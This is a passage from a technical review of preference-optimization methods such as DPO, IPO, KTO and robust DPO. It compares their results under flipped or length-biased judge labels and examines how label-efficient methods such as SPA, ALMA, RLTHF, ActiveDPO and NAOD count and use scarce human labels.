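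A similar method, PLC-DPO, shows the same contrast, as it stays near 54% after two passes but falls from 48.5% to 32.6% after one. It uses the model's current margin to estimate whether each pair's label is right, reversed or close to a tie. Those estimates are probably poor until the model has learned something about the true preferences. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that the method outperformed its closest rival, ROPO, at random flip rates from 5% to 30% in tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

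### When accuracy and win rate disagree

Xu and colleagues, who developed FA-DPO, flipped labels according to the content of each pair. A randomly initialised classifier scored every pair on features such as response length, and they reversed the label of every pair that scored above a threshold. They applied this to 42,400 UltraFeedback pairs, labelled by GPT-4, and to 42,500 pairs from HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which preferred and rejected responses look very different. They trained Pythia-1B and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare its responses with the starting model's on 1,000 prompts. The table gives the results for plain DPO.

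| Dataset and measure | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, accuracy | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| UltraFeedback, win rate | 67.0 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| HH_Golden, accuracy | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| HH_Golden, win rate | 87.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 26.9 |

Ranking accuracy and win rate can each be badly misleading on their own. With 40% of the labels flipped on UltraFeedback, the model ranked the test pairs hardly better than chance but still beat the starting model 64% of the time. With 10% flipped on HH_Golden, accuracy was still 93.5%, but the win rate fell from 87% to 34%.

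DPO can rank the dataset's responses correctly and still shift probability to worse responses outside it, which makes the HH_Golden result less surprising. The UltraFeedback result is harder to explain. Perhaps training changed the model's style in a way that DeepSeek-V3 favoured, whatever the labels were. The first column for UltraFeedback is also not quite comparable with the others, because Xu and colleagues trained on the full 61,100 pairs when they flipped no labels.

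On larger models, noise-tolerant losses hardly helped against these flips. With Llama-3.1-8B and 40% of the UltraFeedback labels reversed, DPO's accuracy was 65.0%, against 66.6% for ROPO, 65.7% for label smoothing and 64.0% for robust DPO. FA-DPO reached 78.9%, but the test suits it unusually well, because FA-DPO looks for flips with the same kind of classifier that produced them. Xu and colleagues restricted FA-DPO to length features to make the match less exact. Even so, its accuracy on Pythia-1B rose from 67.2% to 70.8% as the flip rate increased from 10% to 40%, which is unlikely to happen with a real judge's mistakes.

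### Do IPO and KTO tolerate wrong labels better?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes IPO and KTO as more tolerant of noisy labels than DPO, but gives no measurements. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. The argument that IPO tolerates noise better is that it aims for a fixed margin of $1/(2\beta)$ on each pair, while DPO keeps widening the margin.

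The effect of flips on IPO is easy to calculate. IPO minimises the squared distance between the margin and its target. Over many similar pairs, if a fraction $q$ of the labels favour $y_1$, the best margin is

$$h_1 - h_2 = \frac{2q - 1}{2\beta}$$

Random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ multiply IPO's margin by $1 - 2\varepsilon$, however strong the preference was. At a 20% flip rate, every preference keeps 60% of its margin under IPO. Under DPO, a 70% preference keeps 58% and a 99% preference keeps only 29%, so IPO preserves strong preferences better under random noise. But IPO does not correct for bias. In the earlier example, where the judge's bias toward long answers lowers $q$ to 0.38, IPO's margin is negative too.

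Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (*One Goal, Many Challenges*, 2025) tested IPO on labels biased towards length. They took the UltraFeedback pairs with the largest differences in length, counted the longer response as the winner, and made these pairs 30% or 50% of the training data for Llama-2-7B. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's responses with the starting model's on 150 prompts. The table also gives the percentage of the trained model's responses that were longer than the starting model's.

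| Loss | Win rate, 30% biased | Longer, 30% biased | Win rate, 50% biased | Longer, 50% biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2% | 56.6% | 35.5% | 60.5% |
| IPO | 45.2% | 59.9% | 43.3% | 61.2% |
| Label smoothing | 33.5% | 54.6% | 29.4% | 52.6% |
| Robust DPO | 57.0% | 69.1% | 58.3% | 74.3% |
| CNRPO | 48.9% | 52.6% | 46.2% | 55.3% |

IPO's win rate is eight or nine points above DPO's, but with 150 prompts each figure has a margin of error of about eight points. IPO's responses were shorter than DPO's with 30% biased data, averaging 372 tokens against 407, but slightly longer with 50%, at 426 against 418. Robust DPO had the highest win rate and the longest responses, and the length is expected from a loss that exaggerates whatever most labels favour. GPT-4 may have favoured the longer responses, although it ranked CNRPO's much shorter ones second.

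CNRPO, proposed by Afzali and colleagues, first trains the model on a small set of biased examples so that it shows the bias whenever a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. It then trains the model on the main dataset while pushing it away from the triggered behaviour. The method needs no human correction labels, but the developer has to know which bias to look for and have examples of it.

The same group reversed labels on harmful responses in Anthropic's data and used a reward model to score the results, with higher scores meaning more harm. With 15% of the training data corrupted, robust DPO scored 3.96, DPO 3.67, IPO 3.57, label smoothing 3.28 and CNRPO 2.94. At 5%, robust DPO was slightly better than DPO, and label smoothing was the worst of the five. Robust DPO also did badly at a high flip rate in Xu and colleagues' UltraFeedback test. It was the most accurate of the existing losses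 when 10% to 30% of labels were flipped, but its accuracy fell to 47.7% at 40%, below both DPO and chance. Robust DPO seems reasonable to use when patterned errors are rare, but dangerous when they are common.

The most relevant evidence on KTO comes from Pham and colleagues' image experiments. On their mixture of 1,250 human labels and 3,750 judge labels, KTO had a PickScore of 21.75, against 21.71 for pooled DPO. Adding their correction to KTO raised its score to 21.83, still below DeDPO's 21.91. Switching from DPO to KTO therefore made less difference than adding the correction.

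Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO with 30% and 60% of labels flipped, using GPT-4o mini as one of the evaluators. At 60%, DPO-PRO beat both DPO and Dr. DPO. But most labels are wrong at that rate, so it is best to learn as little as possible from them. DPO-PRO leans towards treating the two responses as equally good, which helps here but doesn't recover the true preferences.

### Spoiling only the judge's labels

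Pham and colleagues ran the tests closest to a real mixture, leaving the 1,250 human labels intact and varying only the 3,750 judge labels. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the filtered Pick-a-Pic pairs and scored its images with PickScore.

Pham and colleagues first changed the judge. Labels from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption, agreed with people's on only 50% of pairs, compared with 83% for Qwen2.5-VL. They report that the corrected model still scored close to its Qwen2.5-VL result when CLIP was the judge. They also tried self-training, in which the image model labels pairs itself. By the end of training, its labels agreed with people's 95% of the time. Pooling those labels gave 21.79, the best pooled score, and correction added only 0.05.

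The next experiment used a judge deliberately biased towards animated images over photorealistic ones. DeDPO beat pooling at every level of accuracy, and by a wider margin than when the errors were random.

Finally, they flipped the judge's labels at random. The correction helped most when half the labels were wrong, scoring 21.65 against 21.56 for pooling. Labels that are wrong half the time are no better than coin tosses, so this setting tests how useless labels affect a mixture. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) likewise treats its own 50% condition as an ablation, a test that removes a component to see what it contributed.

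Using only the 1,250 human labels had given a score of 21.76, better than either mixture, so a developer with this judge should discard the judge's labels. Uninformative labels only add variance, as in the earlier calculation for a single average.

CLIP also agreed with people only half the time, but its labels did no such damage, so the agreement rate alone was a poor guide to how useful the labels were. CLIP's mistakes are presumably patterned, so the model could learn from the human labels where CLIP tends to go wrong and apply this to the other pairs, which it couldn't do with random mistakes. Another possible reason is that PickScore is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so learning some of CLIP's preferences could raise the score directly.

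### Training under unreliable supervision

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, used a weak supervisor's own mistakes instead of flipping labels. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to half of a dataset, then had it answer the other half. A second copy of the small model, trained to pick correct answers over worse ones, acted as the judge. They trained a larger model on the small model's answers with supervised fine-tuning, then on the judge's comparisons with DPO. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following, and the researchers could check results on the first two against correct answers.

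Supervised fine-tuning worked fairly well, and the larger model outperformed the small model that had supervised it. DPO then gave little or no further improvement, and sometimes made the model worse. The table shows accuracy on the mathematics problems over four rounds, with Gemma 2B supervising Mistral 7B.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
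| IPO | 36.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| Label smoothing | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

These DPO runs used only the 15% of comparisons the judge was most confident about. Accuracy after one round was 36%, compared with 32% when DPO used all the comparisons. When Ye and colleagues replaced the judge with an oracle that always picked the better answer, DPO did improve the model, so the judge's unreliable comparisons were at least part of the reason it had failed to before.

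The best value of $\beta$ depended on the labels. With the oracle, a low $\beta$ worked best because it let the model move far from the reference model. With the weak judge, only a narrow range of high values gave any improvement. At a low $\beta$, a half-and-half mixture of oracle and judge labels did worse than oracle labels alone. A high $\beta$ limits how far the model follows wrong labels, but it also stops the model from unlearning mistakes it picked up during fine-tuning.

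Ye and colleagues propose to spend the comparisons on the fine-tuning data instead:

1. Split the example answers into two halves and fine-tune a model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the other half, which it hasn't seen.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one, and replace the existing answer if the new one wins. In the main experiments, at most 15% of the answers change per round.
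4. Fine-tune a fresh model on the improved answers, and repeat.

The answers get better as long as the supervisor chooses correctly more than half the time. A wrong choice leaves one bad answer in the dataset, but no later step widens the margin between it and the better answer. The comparisons are still necessary, because replacing answers without comparing them made performance worse on every task.

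In a version of the experiment with people, paid workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions, with one to two minutes for each, and made 1,000 comparisons per method per round, with up to a minute for each. The model being trained was Llama 3 70B, and GPT-4o scored it. Refinement improved the model faster than DPO over two rounds. DPO improved the model at first and then stalled when $\beta$ was low, and improved it slowly when $\beta$ was high. The pattern most resembled the simulations with reliable comparisons, which suggests that even hurried people could tell which answer was better. The experiment is therefore more informative about poor example answers than about poor preference labels.

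### Two meanings of robustness

Papers on these methods use "robust" to mean tolerant of wrong training labels, but also to mean performing well on prompts or under evaluators that differ from those in training. Kim and colleagues combine the two senses. They say they aim to handle a shift in preferences between training and evaluation, and they simulate that shift by flipping training labels. The loss function treats the two cases alike, because in both the recorded preferences differ from the ones that matter in the end. They are different problems for a developer, because wrong labels can in principle be replaced with better ones, but when two groups of users want different things, neither group's labels are wrong.

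Flipping labels leaves the prompts unchanged, so a model that tolerates flipped labels may still fail on unfamiliar requests. Few of these experiments test unfamiliar requests separately. Pham and colleagues took their test prompts from another benchmark, but they also corrupted the labels, so a low score could come from either change.

Changing the evaluator can change how the methods rank, even if the models stay the same. In Afzali and colleagues' length test, GPT-4 ranked robust DPO first, but a reader who wanted short answers would probably rank it last.

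## Experiments that stretch or target a small set of human labels

Correction uses human labels to measure a judge's error. A developer with only a few hundred or a few thousand human labels can also train a model on that small set (the seed) to label everything else, or choose carefully which pairs to have labelled. Papers on these methods report large reductions in labelling, such as matching the results of a fully labelled dataset with 3% or 7% of its labels. These figures depend heavily on what each paper counted as a label, and in several experiments the labels did not come directly from people.

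### Letting a model label its own responses

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, introduced a method known as SPA. (This group is different from the one behind DPO-PRO.) SPA relies on the fact that a model trained with DPO contains a reward. As in the derivation of DPO, the reward of a response is given by $h$, the change in its log-probability since the start of training. A model trained on the seed can therefore rank new responses without a separate judge:

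1. Train the starting model with DPO on the seed.
2. Have the trained model write two responses to each of a set of new prompts.
3. Label the response with the larger $h$ as the winner, measuring $h$ against the original starting model.
4. Train with DPO on these pairs, using label smoothing on the tenth of them whose labels look least certain.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model and new prompts.

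The seed was 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, or 3.3% of the dataset, and the three rounds used 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. Kim and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against answers from GPT-4. Zephyr, in the last row, has the same base model and fine-tuning data but learned from all of UltraFeedback's labels.

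| Model | Preference labels | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| DPO on the seed | 2,000 | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| SPA | 2,000 | 21.1% | 15.4% |
| Zephyr-7B-β | about 60,000 | 10.0% | 11.8% |

Kim and colleagues describe the seed as human-annotated, but UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so they are stand-ins for human labels. GPT-4 also scored the benchmark. The experiment therefore shows how far 2,000 GPT-4 labels can raise a model's score when GPT-4 is the judge.

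In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) started with the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had no instruction training, and 9,000 labelled items. Human annotators produced 4,000 of these by rating two responses to each of 2,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 10, which gives at most 2,000 comparisons. The other 5,000 were example answers from an open dataset called Daring-Anteater. The paper counts them as human data, but its description of the starting data doesn't say who wrote them.

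ALMA works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the base model on the 5,000 example answers, twice, to get two slightly different models.
2. Show the base model a few seed prompts at a time and have it write new ones. This produced 100 million prompts, which the researchers grouped into a million clusters so that they could draw a varied sample.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the base model on the 4,000 ratings to act as judge. Then have this judge score 20,000 new responses, and train it further on its own scores.
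4. For each of 50,000 prompts, sample 200 responses from the two early models and the latest one, and keep the response that the judge scores highest.
5. Fine-tune the base model afresh on all the responses kept so far, and repeat from step 4 with new prompts.

After ten rounds, the model averaged 8.22 out of 10 on five benchmarks scored by GPT-4o. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta trained with millions of human annotations, scored 8.25. The main recipe doesn't use DPO, but Yasunaga and colleagues also tried DPO, pairing the judge's top-ranked response with a random one. At the sixth round, a different scorer gave the DPO version 8.16 and the main recipe 8.20.

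Changing how the researchers read the judge's scores improved it as much as fine-tuning it on the human ratings did. On RewardBench, a standard test of judges, the base model scored 49.2% when prompted with three examples. Fine-tuning on the ratings raised this to 66.9%. Replacing the judge's single whole-number score with an average over all eleven possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, raised it to 84.6%. Whole-number scores often tie, and averaging separates the tied responses.

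### Labelling responses that already exist

SPA and ALMA generate new text in every round. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, use existing answers instead, including single answers with nothing to compare them with. Their method scores each response by its average log-probability per token under the model in training:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

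where $|y|$ is the length of the response. This is the reward that SimPO uses. Training then goes like this:

1. Calculate the scores of the winners and losers in the labelled pairs, and find the threshold that separates the two groups with the fewest mistakes.
2. Treat each unpaired response above the threshold as a winner, and each one below it as a loser, against an imaginary response that scores exactly at the threshold.
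3. Train on the labelled pairs and the unpaired responses together. The labelled pairs have all the weight at first, and their weight then decays until it equals their share of the data.

Lee and colleagues report that Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained this way on 1% of UltraFeedback (about 600 pairs), consistently beat strong baselines that used 10%. GPT-4 again supplied the labels.

The justification for the threshold is weak. Lee and colleagues prove that if the average scores of labelled winners and losers are far enough apart, then with high probability some threshold puts every winner above every loser. With 600 pairs, their formula requires a gap of about nine standard deviations to guarantee this with 95% probability. They present the theorem as a conceptual foundation, and the working method only looks for the threshold with the fewest errors. The method also uses the same threshold for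 every prompt. An answer that repeats a standard recipe is easier to predict, token by token, than a good poem, so it may score above the threshold for reasons unrelated to preference. Comparing two responses to the same prompt avoids much of this problem.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) keeps the pairs and trains a much simpler labeller:

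1. Run the model on each response in about 500 labelled pairs and record its internal activations at the last token, in layers near the middle of the network.
2. Train a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations passed through a logistic function, to tell winners from losers.
3. Apply the probe to both responses in each of up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs, and label the one with the higher output as the winner.
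4. Train the model on these labels with DPO or a similar method.

One of the three datasets in the study is Anthropic's dialogue data, so here the seed labels did come from people. The probe matched 57% to 62% of the remaining human labels, not far below the agreement between two people on this data, which the paper puts at about 63%. When the models labelled the pairs through an ordinary judge prompt, none of the five tested did better than chance on this dataset, including Qwen 3 14B at 47.2%. The larger models did well on the other two datasets, so the dialogue data was presumably unusually hard for them.

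The study also examined PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. Activations in the pretrained models separated preferred from rejected responses for groups defined by location and age, but this separation was much weaker or absent in the instruction-tuned versions. If this holds generally, seed labels from the intended users are most valuable where their tastes differ from those the judge was trained on.

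### How much of the gain comes from the seed

Expanding a small seed set of human labels increases the number of labels, but it also adds new responses, more training and often a new style, any of which can raise a score.

SPA's gains came partly from length. Its lead over Zephyr was 11 points on the plain win rate but less than 4 on the length-adjusted one. With Llama 3 8B, DPO on the seed had a plain win rate of 25.4% and SPA had 34.8%, but the length-adjusted rates were 24.2% and 25.0%. The reward $h$ is a sum over tokens, so it can easily become biased towards long responses. In later rounds SPA trains only on its own labels, so nothing in those rounds would correct that bias.

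Kim and colleagues also ran SPA with no seed. They used Mistral's instruction-tuned model as the labeller and its base model as the reference, so that $h$ measured what instruction tuning had changed. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.1% to 11.6%. Some improvement is therefore possible without any preference labels, although the instruction tuning used its own training data.

The size of the seed still mattered. The next table gives length-adjusted win rates after two rounds of SPA. (At 3.3%, a third round raised the plain win rate but not the length-adjusted one.)

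| Seed | Labels (approx.) | DPO on the seed | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 480 | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| 1.7% | 1,000 | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 3.3% | 2,000 | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| 10% | 6,000 | 11.4% | 18.5% |

Which 2,000 pairs went into the seed also made a difference. Across three random draws, SPA's result ranged from 13.8% to 16.4%.

In ALMA, most of the improvement came before any preference learning. The base model averaged 4.00 with a few examples in its prompt, and fine-tuning on the 5,000 example answers raised this to 7.94. The judge and ten rounds of training added another 0.28. The 4,000 ratings may have been necessary for that last gain, but Yasunaga and colleagues didn't vary the number of ratings.

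Lee and colleagues' unpaired responses may have helped by being good examples. They came from UltraChat, a large collection of instructional conversations. In conference slides, Lee credits exposure to UltraChat for the detailed, well-structured format of one of the trained model's answers. DPO and SimPO, two of the comparison methods, learn only from pairs, so they would not have had these examples. A fairer baseline would fine-tune on UltraChat first and then run DPO on the same 600 pairs.

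The probe study includes the most useful control, a model trained on the same pairs with random labels. After DPO with probe labels on the dialogue data, Qwen 3 14B beat its pre-DPO version on 71% of prompts and lost on 19%, with another Qwen model as judge. Against the control, it won 48% and lost 43%. Most of the improvement over the pre-DPO version therefore seems to have had little to do with which response in each pair was labelled as better.

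The random-label control also undermines the paper's conclusion that IPO is the method most tolerant of the probe's mistakes. With IPO, probe labels beat 50,000 original labels for three of the five models on the dialogue data. But on UltraFeedback and Nectar, IPO with probe labels lost to IPO with random labels for all five models, often by a lot. Random labels give IPO a target margin of zero, so a model trained on them should stay close to where it started. The probe-label models' losses to it suggest that IPO training did harm in these runs, and comparing two models damaged by training provides little evidence about tolerance.

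The fairest test of the probe uses 500 human labels and compares a model trained on the probe's labels with models trained with DPO directly on different numbers of human labels. Each cell shows the percentage of 500 prompts on which the model trained on the probe's labels won, then the percentage on which it lost. The rest were ties.

| Model | 500 labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
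| Qwen 3 14B | 47–29 | 47–41 | 35–56 | 36–57 | 32–66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38–38 | 33–39 | 30–56 | 26–66 | 24–67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41–30 | 40–34 | 33–51 | 27–62 | 34–61 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34–30 | 36–30 | 30–43 | 27–59 | 26–63 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 28–30 | 29–27 | 15–47 | 13–60 | 17–63 |

For four of the five models, the probe was still ahead at 1,000 direct labels but behind at 2,500. For Gemma, it was level at 500 and behind at 1,000. Spreading 500 labels was therefore typically as effective as using 1,000 to 2,500 direct labels, which is a real reduction but far smaller than the hundredfold one mentioned in the paper's conclusion.

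### Sending people the doubtful pairs

A developer who plans to buy a fixed number of human labels can try to buy the most useful ones. RLTHF, the method of Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, looks for pairs that the judge probably labelled wrongly and asks people about those. The previous account of their experiments covered the baselines, in which people labelled randomly chosen pairs. The full method is a loop:

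1. A judge, GPT-4o in most runs, labels every pair, using a description of the task and written criteria.
2. A reward model learns from the judge's labels.
3. For each pair, subtract the reward of the labelled loser from that of the labelled winner, and rank the pairs by the difference. At the top, the reward model strongly agrees with the judge. At the bottom it disagrees, which means the judge's label there conflicts with its labels on similar pairs.
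4. Find the point near the top where the curve of differences stops falling steeply, for example at +3. Flip the label of every pair below the mirror-image point, −3, without asking anyone.
5. Have people label a batch of pairs starting from that mirror-image point, where the judge's labels are least reliable.
6. Build a new training set from the human-labelled pairs, repeated four times each, and the judge-labelled pairs that rank safely above the doubtful region. Train a new reward model on it and return to step 3.

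Xu and colleagues ran this on a random quarter of each dataset. In every round, people labelled 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the full dataset. Once human labels had reached 6% of the dialogue dataset and 7% of the summary dataset, the researchers used the latest reward model to relabel all the pairs and trained Qwen2.5-3B on the result with DPO.

The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% for dialogue and from 78.8% to 88.0% for summaries. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared responses, the dialogue model beat its starting point 58.1% of the time, against 55.7% for a model trained entirely on human labels. For summaries, RLTHF's win rate was 62.3% with GPT-4o as judge and 62.4% with GPT-4o mini, against 60.2% for full human labelling. Based on these results, Xu and colleagues claim that RLTHF matches the quality of full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the effort.

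Their ablation is at least as informative as the headline result. With GPT-4o mini's initial labels on the dialogue data, the reward model was 75.0% accurate. The table gives its accuracy after five rounds, when people had labelled a fifth of the quarter.

| Version of the loop | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, without repeating them or dropping doubtful pairs | 75.8% | 76.0% |
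| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Human labels on carefully chosen pairs gave almost no benefit when the researchers simply pooled them with the judge's labels. This is expected from the theory of pooling, since the judge's wrong labels on similar pairs outnumbered the human ones. The human labels became useful once the researchers gave them extra weight and removed the doubtful judge labels.

It also makes RLTHF's advantage over random selection hard to interpret. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the random baseline just adds the human labels to the judge's, with no repetition, removal of doubtful pairs or final relabelling by a reward model. Random selection with those steps might have closed much of the gap, but they didn't test it.

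### Who played the human in RLTHF

When the method required a human label during these experiments, the researchers looked it up in the relabelled version of the dataset instead of asking a person. These labels were a crowd's choices that the researchers had edited to match a reward model, and the editing used all of the human labels.

This makes the problem easier because the edited labels follow rules that one reward model has already learned, and another can learn them too. Individual people are much less predictable. If two people agree on only about 63% of the dialogue pairs, as reported in the probe study, no method could predict an individual's choices with close to 89.6% accuracy.

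The editing also removes human error from the pairs where it would do the most damage. Xu and colleagues say that mistakes in the original labels get mixed in with the hard pairs that RLTHF sends to people, and would spread through later rounds. They argue that annotators would make fewer mistakes if they had fewer pairs to label. This is plausible, but some pairs are hard because the two responses are almost equally good. If the judge is right on half of the doubtful pairs and people are right on 60%, each human label adds 0.1 correct labels to the dataset on average. In the experiment, people were right by definition, so with the same judge each label would add 0.5.

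RLTHF is also better at finding scattered mistakes than consistent bias. Suppose the judge always prefers the longer response. The reward model will learn this rule and agree with the judge on those pairs, so they will rank near the top and people will see almost none of them. Xu and colleagues checked a sample from the top of the ranking, less than 0.1% of the data, and found no serious mismatch in their experiments. This check would catch a judge that is badly wrong about easy pairs, but it could miss a bias that affects one top-ranked pair in twenty.

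Human labels chosen this way can't be reused to correct the judge with DeDPO, because DeDPO needs every pair to have a known, nonzero chance of being labelled by a person, and under RLTHF most pairs have no chance. A developer who wants to use both methods could set aside part of the human labelling budget for a random sample of pairs.

### Choosing pairs that would change the model

RLTHF picks pairs by how doubtful the judge's label looks. ActiveDPO, from Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, has no judge labels to start from and picks pairs by how much the model in training could learn from them. For each pair, it calculates the gradient of the DPO reward for both responses and takes the difference, $d = \nabla r(x,y_1) - \nabla r(x,y_2)$. This vector describes how the model's weights would have to move to change its preference between the two. The method then selects the pair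 with the largest value of

$$\sqrt{d^{\top} V^{-1} d}$$

where $V$ is the sum of $d\,d^{\top}$ over the pairs selected so far. Dividing by $V$ in this way lowers the value of a pair that resembles earlier choices. To make the calculation affordable, Lin and colleagues use gradients for only a small set of added weights and compress them to 8,192 numbers. They also scale the gradients to the same length, because otherwise the rule would favour short responses.

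Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO, a method for choosing which response pairs to label, with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. In each round, the model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs, and ActiveDPO selected 50 for labelling. It generally did better than random selection and two earlier methods, though in one setting the methods performed about equally well.

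The labels came from public reward models trained on human preferences, because the responses were new and no person had compared them. The same reward models then scored the trained models on 100 prompts per task. A method that learns more efficiently which responses a reward model scores highly will do well on this test, whether or not people would like the results.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Gemma-2B, each on a different half of the fine-tuning data, then trained both with DPO on three separate sets of preferences. The preference set that gave one version its best win rate gave the other its worst. The most useful pairs to label may therefore depend on what the model has already learned, so a dataset carefully selected for one model may not suit another.

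### Pairs on which bias looks like preference

A judge's labels also vary in how informative they are about human preferences. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation to decide which pairs the judge should label. The human labels come from a separate random sample, so the method needs fewer of them by selecting more informative judge labels.

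They model a person's preference as $\sigma(X\theta)$ and the judge's as $\sigma(X\theta + Wa)$. Here $X$ describes the differences between the two responses that people care about, and $\theta$ is how much people care about them. The term $W$ describes the differences that bias the judge, and $a$ is the strength of that bias.

Suppose people care about accuracy, and the judge does too but is also biased towards length. If the more accurate answer is the longer one in every pair and the judge picks it 90% of the time, the log-odds are 2.2. More pairs of this kind can't show how much of that comes from accuracy and how much from length. Now suppose we add pairs in which the more accurate answer is shorter, and the judge picks the more accurate answer only 38% of the time, for log-odds of −0.5. Averaging the two values cancels the effect of length and leaves 0.85, which corresponds to people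 preferring the more accurate answer 70% of the time. This assumes that people don't care about length. If they might, only human labels can separate their preference for length from the judge's.

In the simplest case, with one kind of preference and one kind of bias, the information in judge labels about human preferences is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is roughly the correlation between $X$ and $W$ across the selected pairs. At a correlation of 0.9, less than a fifth of the apparent information remains. The method, called nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), chooses the set of pairs with the most information left after this adjustment. It gives more weight to errors in $\theta$ that would change which responses a model prefers.

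Du and colleagues tested NAOD on 49,635 real human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. The test covered 17 judges, budgets of 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and 15 random splits of the data. Every method started from the same estimate, based on 128 earlier comparisons. The table gives averages over all judges, budgets and splits. Proxy regret measures the distance between an imagined model's preferences when derived from the estimated rewards and when derived from a reference estimate, so lower is better.

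| How the judge's pairs were chosen | Proxy regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human votes |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels of either kind | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| No judge labels, new human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Standard design (D-optimal) | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Same design as NAOD, without the adjustment for bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD's regret was 29.1% lower than that of the unadjusted design. Its accuracy rose from 57.82% with no new labels to 58.27%, which was 0.06 points higher than the unadjusted design's. It was also 0.05 points more accurate than randomly chosen judge pairs, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses 50%, so it can stay the same even when the probabilities improve. Even so, a developer would have trouble noticing differences this small.

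NAOD helped most when judge labels were scarce. Compared with the unadjusted design, it cut regret by half with 32 human labels and 256 judge labels, but by only 15% with 128 and 1,024. It reduced regret for 15 of the 17 judges, and tended to help more when a judge's bias was hard to tell apart from preference.

The small budgets don't include 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, which Du and colleagues used to learn what $X$ and $W$ should contain. They fitted the reference estimate on the human labels from the same pool, so a developer with those labels could get a perfect score on this measure by fitting the rewards to them directly and ignoring the judge. NAOD makes more sense for a developer who has already studied a judge thoroughly and now needs to apply it to new users or a new task, but the experiment didn't test that.

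NAOD also needs enough past data on the judge, because a poor estimate of the judge's bias leads it to avoid the wrong pairs. In simulations, it did worse than the unadjusted design when the earlier sample was a quarter or half the size of the new one, about the same when the two were equal, and better when the earlier sample was twice as large.

The experiment estimated rewards with two adjustable numbers for human preference, using fixed text features from a small Qwen model. It did not train a language model, and whether pairs chosen this way would improve a model trained with DPO is an open question.

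### Why "3%", "7%" and "a few hundred" are not comparable

Each headline figure counts one kind of label at one stage of training and omits much of what the result depended on.

| Method | Headline figure | Who supplied those labels | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | 3.3% (2,000 pairs) | GPT-4 | Supervised fine-tuning data and 58,000 further prompts |
| Lee and colleagues | 1% (about 600 pairs) | GPT-4 | Unpaired UltraChat answers and the data behind Mistral-7B-Instruct |
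| ALMA | Under 1% (9,000 items) | People for 4,000 ratings, unclear for 5,000 answers | 100 million sampled responses, made and used in five days on 512 processors |
| Activation probe | 500 pairs | People, for the dialogue data | 50,000 ready-made pairs of responses and supervised fine-tuning data |
| RLTHF | 6–7% (about 9,700 and 6,500 pairs) | People, with labels edited by a reward model | All the other human labels, which trained that reward model, and a judge label for every pair |
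| ActiveDPO | 50 pairs per round | Reward models | The human labels that trained the reward models |
| NAOD | 32–512 labels | Chatbot Arena users | 8,703 earlier comparisons and 256–1,024 judge labels |

The percentages also have different denominators. RLTHF's 6% of the dialogue data is almost five times as many labels as SPA's 3.3% of UltraFeedback. ALMA's "less than 1%" is a share of the millions of annotations behind Llama 3 Instruct, many of which presumably served purposes that ALMA's five benchmarks don't measure. Yasunaga and colleagues leave safety training to future work. A larger denominator makes any method seem to need fewer human labels, even if the extra labels were redundant.

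The methods also had to meet different standards. SPA had to beat Zephyr with GPT-4 as the judge, RLTHF had to match a model trained on edited labels with Claude as the judge, and NAOD had to approach a reference estimate without generating any text.

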